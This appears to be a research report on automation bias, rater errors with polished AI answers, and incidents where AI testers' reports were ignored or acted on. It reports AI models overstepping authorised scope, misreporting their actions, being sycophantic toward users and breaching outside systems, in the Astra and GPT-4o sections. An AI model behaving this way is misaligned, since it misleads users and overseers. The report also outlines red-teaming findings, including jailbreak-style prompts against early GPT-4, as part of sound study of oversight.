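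Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when they passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and told students what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

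Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Skitka calls these commission errors, and they more closely resemble accepting a wrong AI grade.

Like the Greek teachers, the students deferred to a machine they did not rate very highly. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was actually right 94% of the time. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds, although Skitka also asked about this only afterwards.

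The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses to 89. With it, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. An airline might accept that trade, but a developer that employs people specifically to find a machine's mistakes would be losing the responses it pays for.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. After the usual training, students followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Training that covered omission and commission errors lowered the average to 2.59, or 43% of the wrong instructions. Telling students that they must verify instructions produced an average of 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement.

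Professional pilots are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful.

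### Not checking, self-doubt and reluctance

People who accept a machine's wrong output may not have checked it. They may have checked it, seen a conflict, and concluded that they were mistaken. Or they may be confident that the machine is wrong but reluctant to overrule it, perhaps because they expect more blame for a mistake of their own than for one they share with the machine. Only this last group stays silent about an error they are confident they have found. Those who didn't check haven't noticed the error, and those who doubt themselves aren't sure there is one to report.

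Skitka tried to find out whether students had ignored the gauges or had read them and given them too little weight. 70 students read a scenario in which they heard a bang and smelled smoke on a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport over 18 choices.

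Students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference for the computer when both sources were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges, since people who were shown both readings weighed them sensibly.

This evidence is indirect because the students were reading a scenario, had no joystick to handle, and knew exactly how reliable each source was. The Greek teachers also had the correct information in front of them, but the AI label still affected their marks. The results may differ because Skitka first made sure students understood what each source recommended, whereas a teacher could enter a mark without counting the correct parts.

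In two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, people often preferred to act when one source reported a problem and the other did not. This preference may have contributed to the commission errors in the simulator, where following the aid meant pressing a button. A rater who accepts an answer usually does nothing further, so a preference for action would encourage raters to flag errors.

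### Warned that the AI could be wrong

"It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested almost exactly that kind of warning in three experiments, with mixed results.

Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. Some had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and others if most were light. After showing in practice trials that they could apply the rule, they classified 60 samples with an AI recommendation above each, then 25 without help. Ten of the 60 recommendations were wrong, all on samples with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants had only two options, so misclassifying one of these ten samples meant giving the same answer as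 the AI.

In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants first read that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The unwarned participants followed about 30% of the wrong recommendations, and the warned ones about 17%. Yet when the researchers asked afterward, 81.6% of the unwarned participants and 93% of the warned ones said they had detected errors in the AI's results.

Vicente and Matute don't report separately how often participants who said they had detected errors followed the wrong advice, but their figures give a range. Unwarned participants followed 29.5% of the wrong recommendations overall, and 18.4% of these participants said they had detected no errors. Even if that 18.4% followed all ten wrong recommendations, the others must have followed at least 14% of them on average. If the 18.4% followed none, the figure for the others would be 36%. The same calculation for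 warned participants gives between 11% and 18%.

People who said they had detected errors therefore accepted some of the AI's mistakes, but they may not have recognised those particular mistakes at the time. They could have spotted the error on one sample and missed it on the next, or realised only later that the AI had been unreliable. The warning may also have prompted people to say they had seen errors. Memory is unreliable too, and Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared.

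In the third experiment, with 243 participants, the groups with AI help followed more of the last five wrong recommendations than of the first five, so they did not learn to resist the errors.

The general warning also had much less effect in that experiment. Warned participants followed 32% of the wrong recommendations and unwarned ones 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A new group that classified the same samples without AI help got only 4% wrong, so most people could evidently do the task on their own.

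The AI still affected participants' answers after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the 60/40 samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had its help. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning limited the bias people carried over from the AI. The second experiment supports this more strongly, with error rates of about 28% without the warning and 14% with it. In the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at this stage.

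A more specific warning, such as one giving the AI's error rate, might work better. In the first experiment, 175 students worked with an AI that was wrong on one sample in six. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones. Those who had read that 80% were correct followed 20%, and those who had read neither followed 29%. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. The warning did not increase students' mistakes on samples where the AI was right, so a platform could try it with little risk.

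### What each experiment can rule out

The experiments differ in how well they can tell apart the reasons for accepting a wrong output.

| Experiment | Not checking | Self-doubt | Reluctance to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Engine scenario | Prevented by the design | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Greek teachers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
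| Tissue samples, AI on | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Tissue samples, AI off | Cannot explain copying | Possible, as is a changed rule | No advice to overrule |

The list of correct parts made the exercise equally easy under both labels, so the effect in the harsh version must come from what teachers thought about the source. Goulas and colleagues argue that the list isolates teachers' reluctance to override the AI. But a teacher who trusts an algorithm's arithmetic might skip the counting, or might count four correct parts and wonder whether the algorithm's score reflected something in the marking scheme that the teacher had missed. The researchers did not ask teachers privately what score they thought was right, so the gap could reflect any of these reactions.

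Vicente and Matute's unassisted phase is more informative, because a participant who is merely reluctant to contradict the AI should classify correctly once it is off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants misclassified 31 percentage points more of the 60/40 samples than the unassisted group while the AI was on, and 18 points more after it was turned off. More than half of the AI's effect persisted when there was no advice to contradict. Some participants had probably come to misread samples of this kind, although others may just have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers. The rest of the effect may partly reflect reluctance, but participants may also have looked more carefully once they had no recommendation to copy.

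Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow AI advice against their own judgement to avoid conflict and blame, but they did not test this. A researcher could test it by asking each participant for three verdicts: one before the AI's recommendation appears, an official one afterwards, and a private one with no consequences. Participants who start with the right answer, officially switch to the AI's wrong one, and privately return to the right one are staying silent about an error they noticed. Those who also give the wrong answer privately have changed their minds. Participants who never give the right answer either missed the error or could not judge it.

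### From one exercise to hundreds of answers

Most raters judge an AI's answer directly, without a suggested verdict. The Greek experiment is closer to the work of reviewers who check a score from another rater or an automatic grader. For them, the dangerous mistake is usually approving a generous score for a false answer, as in the lenient version of the experiment. Teachers' marks were furthest from fair in that version, and it made no detectable difference whether they believed the score came from a colleague or an algorithm. Warning reviewers only about AI scores would therefore miss much of the problem. A developer could instead hide the score until the reviewer has entered an independent one, although this would take longer.

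A single exercise also gives teachers no chance to learn how reliable a grader is. The tissue-sample experiments and the simulator study are closer to a rater's shift in this respect, with 60 recommendations in about 13 minutes and 100 events in just over an hour, and people still followed wrong advice in both. But participants in the tissue experiments got no feedback after the practice trials, whereas some raters find out through gold questions or reviews that they have approved an error. Such feedback might make them more careful, while fatigue over a full day could have the opposite effect.

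Errors may also be rarer in real work than in the Greek experiment, where every suggested score was wrong. If an AI grader is wrong once in a hundred answers, a reviewer has to check 100 scores on average to find one error, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. The short experiments show little about how people behave after weeks of finding almost no errors.

Teachers are also used to having the final say on a mark, whereas raters follow a client's guide and may lose work by disagreeing with it. Raters should therefore defer more than teachers do. On the other hand, the teachers' marks didn't affect real students, and some teachers might have taken more care if they had.

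A trial that the same team registered in February 2026 could answer part of the question about repetition. In *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) plan to survey teachers several times during an AI training programme and show them AI grades of varying strictness. The surveys could show whether the same teachers get better at correcting harsh grades, though they would include far fewer judgements than a rater makes in a week.

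## Polished answers and the errors raters miss or excuse

The Greek teachers had a list of the parts the student got right, but someone rating a chatbot's answer usually has to find the errors unaided, in prose that reads equally smoothly whether it is true or false. Good writing might keep the rater from noticing a false date (non-detection), or it might lead a rater who has noticed the date to score the answer well anyway. There is fair experimental evidence for the first effect, but little evidence for the second beyond some written comments in a small Portuguese study.

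### Three evaluators and four chatbots

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. Three evaluators judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two analysts also judged the answers before reading the evaluators' forms. All five were researchers in communication technology who knew the purpose of the study.

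| Round | Questions | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten, about real events such as the 2024 Olympics | Scores from 1 to 5 on named criteria, with explanations |
| 2 | Seven everyday problems, such as a refund for a late bus | Scores from 1 to 5 on plainly worded questions, including satisfaction |
| 3 | Six, mostly designed to mislead, some about things that don't exist | "Yes" or "no" to having noticed any errors or gaps, with a description after a "yes" |

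In the first two rounds, the evaluators tended to like long answers with many references. They were satisfied with Gemini's answer about the late bus, which ran to 1,551 words, compared with 386 for Le Chat's. On a question about crime in Portugal, they rated Gemini's credibility above Le Chat's, although the analysts considered more than half of Gemini's nine credible references irrelevant. One evaluator called an answer too brief, though the analysts thought it was complete.

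Oliveira and colleagues did not vary length or references separately from content, so they cannot show that either caused the higher scores. The evaluators were also inconsistent, sometimes marking down answers with sound references.

### Faults excused and faults nobody mentioned

In a few cases the evaluators noticed a fault but still scored the answer well. DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lacked 48 of its references. One evaluator remarked that some were missing but that the two available were credible. The average score was close to 5, so that evaluator is unlikely to have given a low score. When Le Chat described the obstacles facing Brazilians who move to Portugal, the evaluators asked for more reliable sources, such as government websites, but still rated the answer's credibility positively.

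Evaluators also disagreed about how much a fault should lower a score. One gave an answer about a train journey the minimum score for relevance because it contained no actual timetable. Another made the same complaint but gave a middling score. The third gave the maximum without comment, and may have missed the omission or thought it unimportant.

The analysts found other faults that no evaluator mentioned. Gemini assumed that a teacher was Portuguese and then discussed Beijing. DeepSeek wrote that migrants enter Portugal with a job contract, and later that a job-seeker's visa would be enough. Le Chat gave the wrong telephone number for a bus company.

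The third round included a question about a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. All three evaluators objected when Le Chat described the charter as real. Gemini correctly stated that there was no such charter, but then listed the changes UNESCO had supposedly made, and none of the evaluators reported the problem. They may have trusted the rest of the answer because its opening was correct.

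Oliveira and colleagues generally treat unmentioned faults as unnoticed. But the forms in the first two rounds asked for explanations especially when a score was neither the highest nor the lowest. An evaluator who saw a slip and still gave a 5 had less reason to write it down, so the study may undercount errors that evaluators noticed but excused.

The analysts could also be wrong about what counted as a fault. They describe the EU's AI Act as a directive or guideline that governments may or may not implement, when it is a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

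### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of wording by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other answers were written in simpler or more complex language, or without special instructions. One group of paid raters gave each answer an overall score, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

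| Wording | Answers raters marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but raters reported them less than a third as often. The gap between the two groups grew from 5 percentage points to 22.

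These raters are more likely to have missed errors than excused them. They only had to answer yes or no to a question about factual accuracy, so they had little reason to excuse an error they had seen. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 for a pair of answers and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error. A rater who can check only one or two claims will probably choose those that sound doubtful.

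The size of the effect is uncertain. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers, and the 12.5% represents only seven or eight errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they may have contained different errors.

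*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids that last problem by changing only individual words in the explanations, such as "might" to "definitely". It assigns the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contains an error.

### Explanations and citations in newer tests

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too difficult for them to check, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Since participants gained nothing by accepting an answer they thought was wrong, the results show that they failed to notice errors, rather than noticing them and staying silent.

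Participants who saw answers alone accepted about 61% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for each answer raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. With arguments both for and against, participants accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only weakly, because most of the additional answers people accepted were right. Each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a difference of four or even seven points. Two-sided explanations are still promising for developers, who could show raters the case against an answer before they judge it.

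Citations can make an answer more appealing even when they don't support its claims. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared two answers based on web searches. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and those with more citations. In about 800 conversations analyzed more closely, citations irrelevant to the claim beside them helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). In the usual preference formula, a one-unit lead on either measure gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning.

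These are correlations, and a language model decided which citations were relevant. A vote also doesn't show whether the voter opened the link. Some voters may have found a citation useless but preferred the answer for other reasons.

Researchers judging scientific answers seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) found that they favoured supporting citations and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé III and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers. An answer one standard deviation ahead in citation count was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and length made no significant difference. However, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that citation count had an almost decisive effect on votes about literature reviews, even when the text discussed each work only briefly.

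The evidence on length alone is also mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of an assistant's answers and how persuasive they were, although its design could not fully separate the effect of length from that of personalisation.

### When trained models like vague answers more than people do

Reward models trained on raters' choices favour polish, as we would expect if raters often fell for it, but this is poor evidence about the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared what people and models prefer when two answers differ mainly in style. A language model rewrote each answer to add one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in each pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

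The human majority preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. The human majority preferred the answer with jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models in 47.5%. The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. In one example about research on clarifying questions, people chose an answer with technical detail, while the model chose a list of broad headings.

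A model can learn to favor longer answers even from raters who make no mistakes. Suppose that raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, and that the accurate one is also longer in 70 of 100 pairs. A reward model that can measure length more easily than truth could predict 70 of the choices from length alone. It might then score a long false answer above a short true one.

The data behind these reward models show some imbalances of this kind. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was. They may have liked the format, or the lists may have had better content. In the controlled pairs, people liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so not every stylistic preference comes from training.

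This comparison doesn't show that ordinary raters aren't fooled by polish, either. Three researchers from the study judged the vague answers because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Hired raters judged the other features, but they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per feature, so they had more reason to read closely than a rater halfway through a shift. The researchers also planted no factual errors in the answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether people who dislike padding would notice a false date in a well-written paragraph.

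### One score or several

Even a rater who sees the false date may have nowhere to record it. If the rater can give only a single overall score, they have to weigh the error against everything else in the answer, and the developer sees only the score.

Suppose two raters each compare a polished answer containing a false date with a plain, correct one. They score accuracy and style from 1 to 5, then weight accuracy at 40% and style at 60% in their overall opinion. The first rater notices the false date but loves the writing, while the second misses the error and finds the writing ordinary.

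| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Overall, accuracy 40% | Overall, accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, first rater | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Polished, second rater | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Plain, both raters | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

If the form has room only for an overall score, both raters give the polished answer 3.8 and prefer it to the plain one, so the developer can't tell that one of them noticed the error. With separate scores, the developer can see that the first rater gave the polished answer 2 for accuracy, and can give accuracy more weight. When accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the first rater's scores come to 4.4 for the plain answer and 2.6 for the polished one. The second rater's scores still favour the polished answer, because changing the weights can't correct for an error the rater missed.

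The first rater saw an error and didn't flag it, but didn't conceal anything. The rater was asked how good the answer was and gave an honest opinion. Better pay or protection from dismissal would not change that score, but a separate question about accuracy might reveal the error.

Factual errors seem to have little effect on real overall scores. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared one group's overall scores with the errors a second group marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Since different people did the two jobs, the scorers may have missed the errors or thought them minor.

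Raters' overall preferences can also depend on qualities that their separate judgements leave out. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed equally often (72.3%) with a human's and an AI's sentence-by-sentence comments on a text. Yet 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, a difference the paper attributes to style and structure.

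Separate scores only help if raters judge each quality separately. Psychologists have long known about the halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings of particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they showed raters answers to the wrong question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the facts were no worse. The evaluators in Portugal likewise confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges assess one criterion at a time to limit such effects, and a developer could ask human raters to do the same.

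Another option is to ask raters about errors before asking for an overall score. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who marked errors first gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than did the scores of raters who were not asked about errors. The researchers concluded that looking for errors first had influenced the scores.

Another possible explanation is that in the first group, the same person marked the errors and gave the score, so a false date that they missed affected neither. In the second group, different people did the two tasks and may have noticed different things. The scores would therefore match the marked errors better in the first group even if the order of the questions had no effect. To test the order, a researcher would have to give every rater both sets of questions and randomly vary which came first.

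The third-round form in Portugal asked only about errors, and evaluators reported a problem in more than 55% of cases. This doesn't show that the form worked better, because the questions had also changed and most were now designed to produce errors. The form also required a description after a "yes" but nothing after a "no", so raters on a long shift might learn to answer "no" to save work, as survey respondents did with filter questions. A developer could remove this incentive by asking for a short note after either answer, such as which claim the rater had checked.

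## Red-teamers and testers who did report, and what happened

Even a well-designed form helps only if someone acts on what testers write in it. In three incidents between 2022 and 2025, people testing AI products told the companies about problems and got no answer, a refusal, or a decision to go ahead anyway. Their reports failed when someone at the company had to decide what to do about them.

### Nathan Labenz and early GPT-4

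In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave Nathan Labenz early access to GPT-4 because his company, Waymark, was a customer. He thought the staff he spoke to underestimated the model, so he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. He spent the next two months as an unpaid red-teamer, working 80 hours a week, he recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023). By his count, about 30 people took part and only half were engaged. OpenAI gave them little coaching or feedback and did not tell them when it planned to release the model.

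The first version Labenz tested tried to satisfy any request. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave him a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz says he told OpenAI everything as he saw it. He supported the release of GPT-4 because he expected the good to outweigh the bad. But he warned that OpenAI did not have the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the release. Staff thanked him for the feedback but would not answer.

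Labenz was more concerned about how OpenAI would decide on a release than about any particular bad answer, but the people running the red team could not or would not discuss that decision. Friends in AI safety research suggested he speak to OpenAI's board, which had the power to act. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

Another red-teamer Labenz had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. Staff then called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the programme because, he says, they had heard he was talking to people outside the company. When the board member looked into the matter, staff told her he was not to be trusted. She thanked him and said she would pursue it internally.

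Labenz is the only source for OpenAI's reasons. He says the company objected to his conversations with outsiders, not to his findings. It had grounds to object, since he had discussed an unreleased model with friends. But a red-teamer who may not consult anyone cannot check whether a worry is serious, and a board member is part of the company's own oversight.

Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and safety controls that he found far more effective than those he had tested. The launch reassured him, although nothing in his account shows that his report influenced it.

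He went public in November 2023, after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed him, says he first told the story on 22 November. By then, one of his red-team prompts, which told the model to act as a "social hacker" and trick a target, had worked on every version of GPT-4 for more than a year, though the newest version refused the original wording and complied with a subtler one.

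Labenz had not publicised this earlier, partly because he didn't want to popularise criminal uses and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. If he had already given the company the prompt, as he implies, then he had told the people who could fix the fault. Still, even a tester willing to approach the board kept a known weakness from the public, partly to protect that relationship.

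### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the limits of the company's Copilot Designer in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Copilot Designer uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to make images from written prompts. The prompt "car accident" could produce an image of a sexualised woman in underwear kneeling beside a wreck. Windows Central reported that other images showed demons about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader next to mutilated children.

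Other sources supported Jones's account. CNBC produced similar images, and Tom's Hardware also got offensive ones when testing for its article *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. OpenAI had acknowledged in October 2023 that DALL-E 3 sometimes added "suggestive or borderline racy content" that users had not asked for, according to Quartz, and Jones called the fault a "known issue".

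Jones first warned Microsoft in December 2023 and spent three months trying to get the problem addressed. He repeatedly urged the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and says it refused. Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, a repost of a news story, adds Jones's allegation that Microsoft's lawyers blocked his attempts to alert the public.

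In March 2024 he wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and posted the letter on LinkedIn. WHDH reported that he criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children. He also asked Microsoft's board to investigate the decision to keep marketing it.

Microsoft replied that it had recommended Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024). This seems inconsistent with his three months of internal reports, but the two accounts could both be true if he had complained to managers or product teams rather than through the formal procedure. Neither side published the internal correspondence.

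Two days after the letter became public, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the prompts, though the prompt "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the change when the internal reports had not, but Microsoft may already have been working on it.

Microsoft's managers knew that the tool made the images and kept it available, presumably because they thought the harm tolerable or the remedy too costly. A better reporting form would have done little to help Jones, who needed someone with the authority to overrule those managers.

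### A GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

In the third incident, it was mostly OpenAI's own staff who noticed the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

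OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, which the company informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

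The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it.

The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

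The testers used a reporting channel to reach people who could stop the release, but their concerns were overruled. They had also only partly detected the fault. Someone who finds a model's tone wrong may be noticing that it agrees too much, without recognising this as a danger to a user in distress.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a test for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

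### How a good score outweighs a correct doubt

Software developer Simon Willison, writing about the post on his blog, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). But a score is often better evidence than an impression, and a company that stopped a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. A good score should settle a doubt only if the score would have been worse had the doubt been correct.

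Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers flag 60 of the faulty updates and 180 of the 900 sound ones as feeling off. A flagged update then has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being faulty.

Suppose the company also looks at its metrics, which come out well for 90% of sound updates. A good result should reassure the company less if faulty updates often get one too.

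| Faulty updates that get good metrics | Faulty, with uneasy testers and good metrics | Sound, with uneasy testers and good metrics | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, because the metrics usually detect the fault | 12 | 162 | 7% |
| 90%, because the metrics cannot detect it | 54 | 162 | 25% |
| 100%, because users like the fault | 60 | 162 | 27% |

If a faulty release does ten times as much damage as a delay, the company should wait whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. So it should release the update in the first case and hold it back in the others. A manager who assumes that the metrics cover the fault, when they don't, will mistake a 25% risk for a 7% one. The calculation also assumes that the testers' unease doesn't depend on the metrics.

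The GPT-4o update was close to the last row. No release test measured sycophancy, and the A/B test counted reactions such as thumbs-up ratings from users who may like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so it trained the model partly to win approval and then treated approval as a sign that the training had worked. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using this feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

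Numbers are also easier to use in a meeting, because a manager can compare a score with the last release's, add it to other scores and defend it afterwards. If a tester says only that a model feels "slightly off", engineers don't know what to change or how to judge whether a revised model has fixed the problem. The newsletter Interconnects points out that testers find odd models hard to judge, can talk themselves into either opinion, and feel that relying on such judgements is risky. OpenAI's post confirms that good metrics outweighed the testers' doubts, but the company did not publish a record of the discussion, so these explanations of how that happened are inferences.

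Hindsight may also make the testers' unease look more informative than it was. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If, in the example, they felt uneasy about 60% of sound updates as well as 60% of faulty ones, the chance of a fault when they felt uneasy would still be 10%. A company could find out whether testers' unease predicts faults by asking them before every release how likely they think a serious problem is, and comparing their answers with what happens.

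A tester can also turn a vague doubt into a measurement. Someone who finds a model too agreeable could write 50 messages in which a user proposes a bad idea, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and send them to the old and new versions. If the old version endorses 5 of the ideas and the new one endorses 20, the team can weigh that increase against the A/B result. The test takes a few hours, but the tester first has to work out what feels wrong, which nobody at OpenAI fully did before the release.

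### GPT-6.1 Astra had a score against it

Internal tests led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. Researchers raised concerns during the testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

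*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model too careful about scope may give up when a task becomes difficult.

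This fits part of what OpenAI promised in 2025. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. By 2026, a poor result on deception could help stop a flagship model's release. But two scores supported the researchers' concern about Astra, so the case does not show that OpenAI would now hold back a model that merely felt wrong to its testers.

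The company was also under more pressure in 2026. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, places the decision amid a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had breached outside systems, including an Australian health statistics site. Another release that went wrong would have hurt the company more than in April 2025, so a smaller chance of a fault was enough to justify waiting.

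OpenAI still relies heavily on measurement. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) opens by arguing that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it. Besides fixed tests, the company describes monitoring models during training and use, and stress-testing their alignment through adversarial auditing. Auditors may have more room than a fixed test allows to investigate a suspicion that no score measures yet.

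In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same objection applies to the three earlier incidents, in which Labenz, Jones and the GPT-4o testers all depended on a company to act against its own release or product. Only Jones took his complaint to a public authority.

### What an ignored report teaches other testers

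People who see a colleague's report ignored may conclude that reporting is useless and stop doing it, which is called acquiescent silence. Suppose a tester reports a problem only if she thinks there is at least a 40% chance that someone will act on it. She has seen one report lead to a fix and another ignored, so she estimates the chance at 50% and reports the next problem. If that report is ignored too, her estimate falls to about 33%, and she stops reporting.

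A tester who stops sending reports because she thinks managers rarely act on them may never revise that belief. Even if a new manager starts acting on 80% of reports, she won't find out from her own experience. If she tells three new colleagues that nobody reads the reports, they may never send one. To change their minds, the company would have to tell its testers what became of earlier reports, including other people's.

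None of the three incidents shows this happening. There is no evidence that other members of Labenz's red team spoke up less after his removal, or that Microsoft engineers stopped reporting bad images. OpenAI's published admission that it should have listened to its testers may even have encouraged them. The best support for the effect comes from research on ordinary workplaces and from annotators whose suggestions led to no changes, so applying it to red-teamers is an inference.

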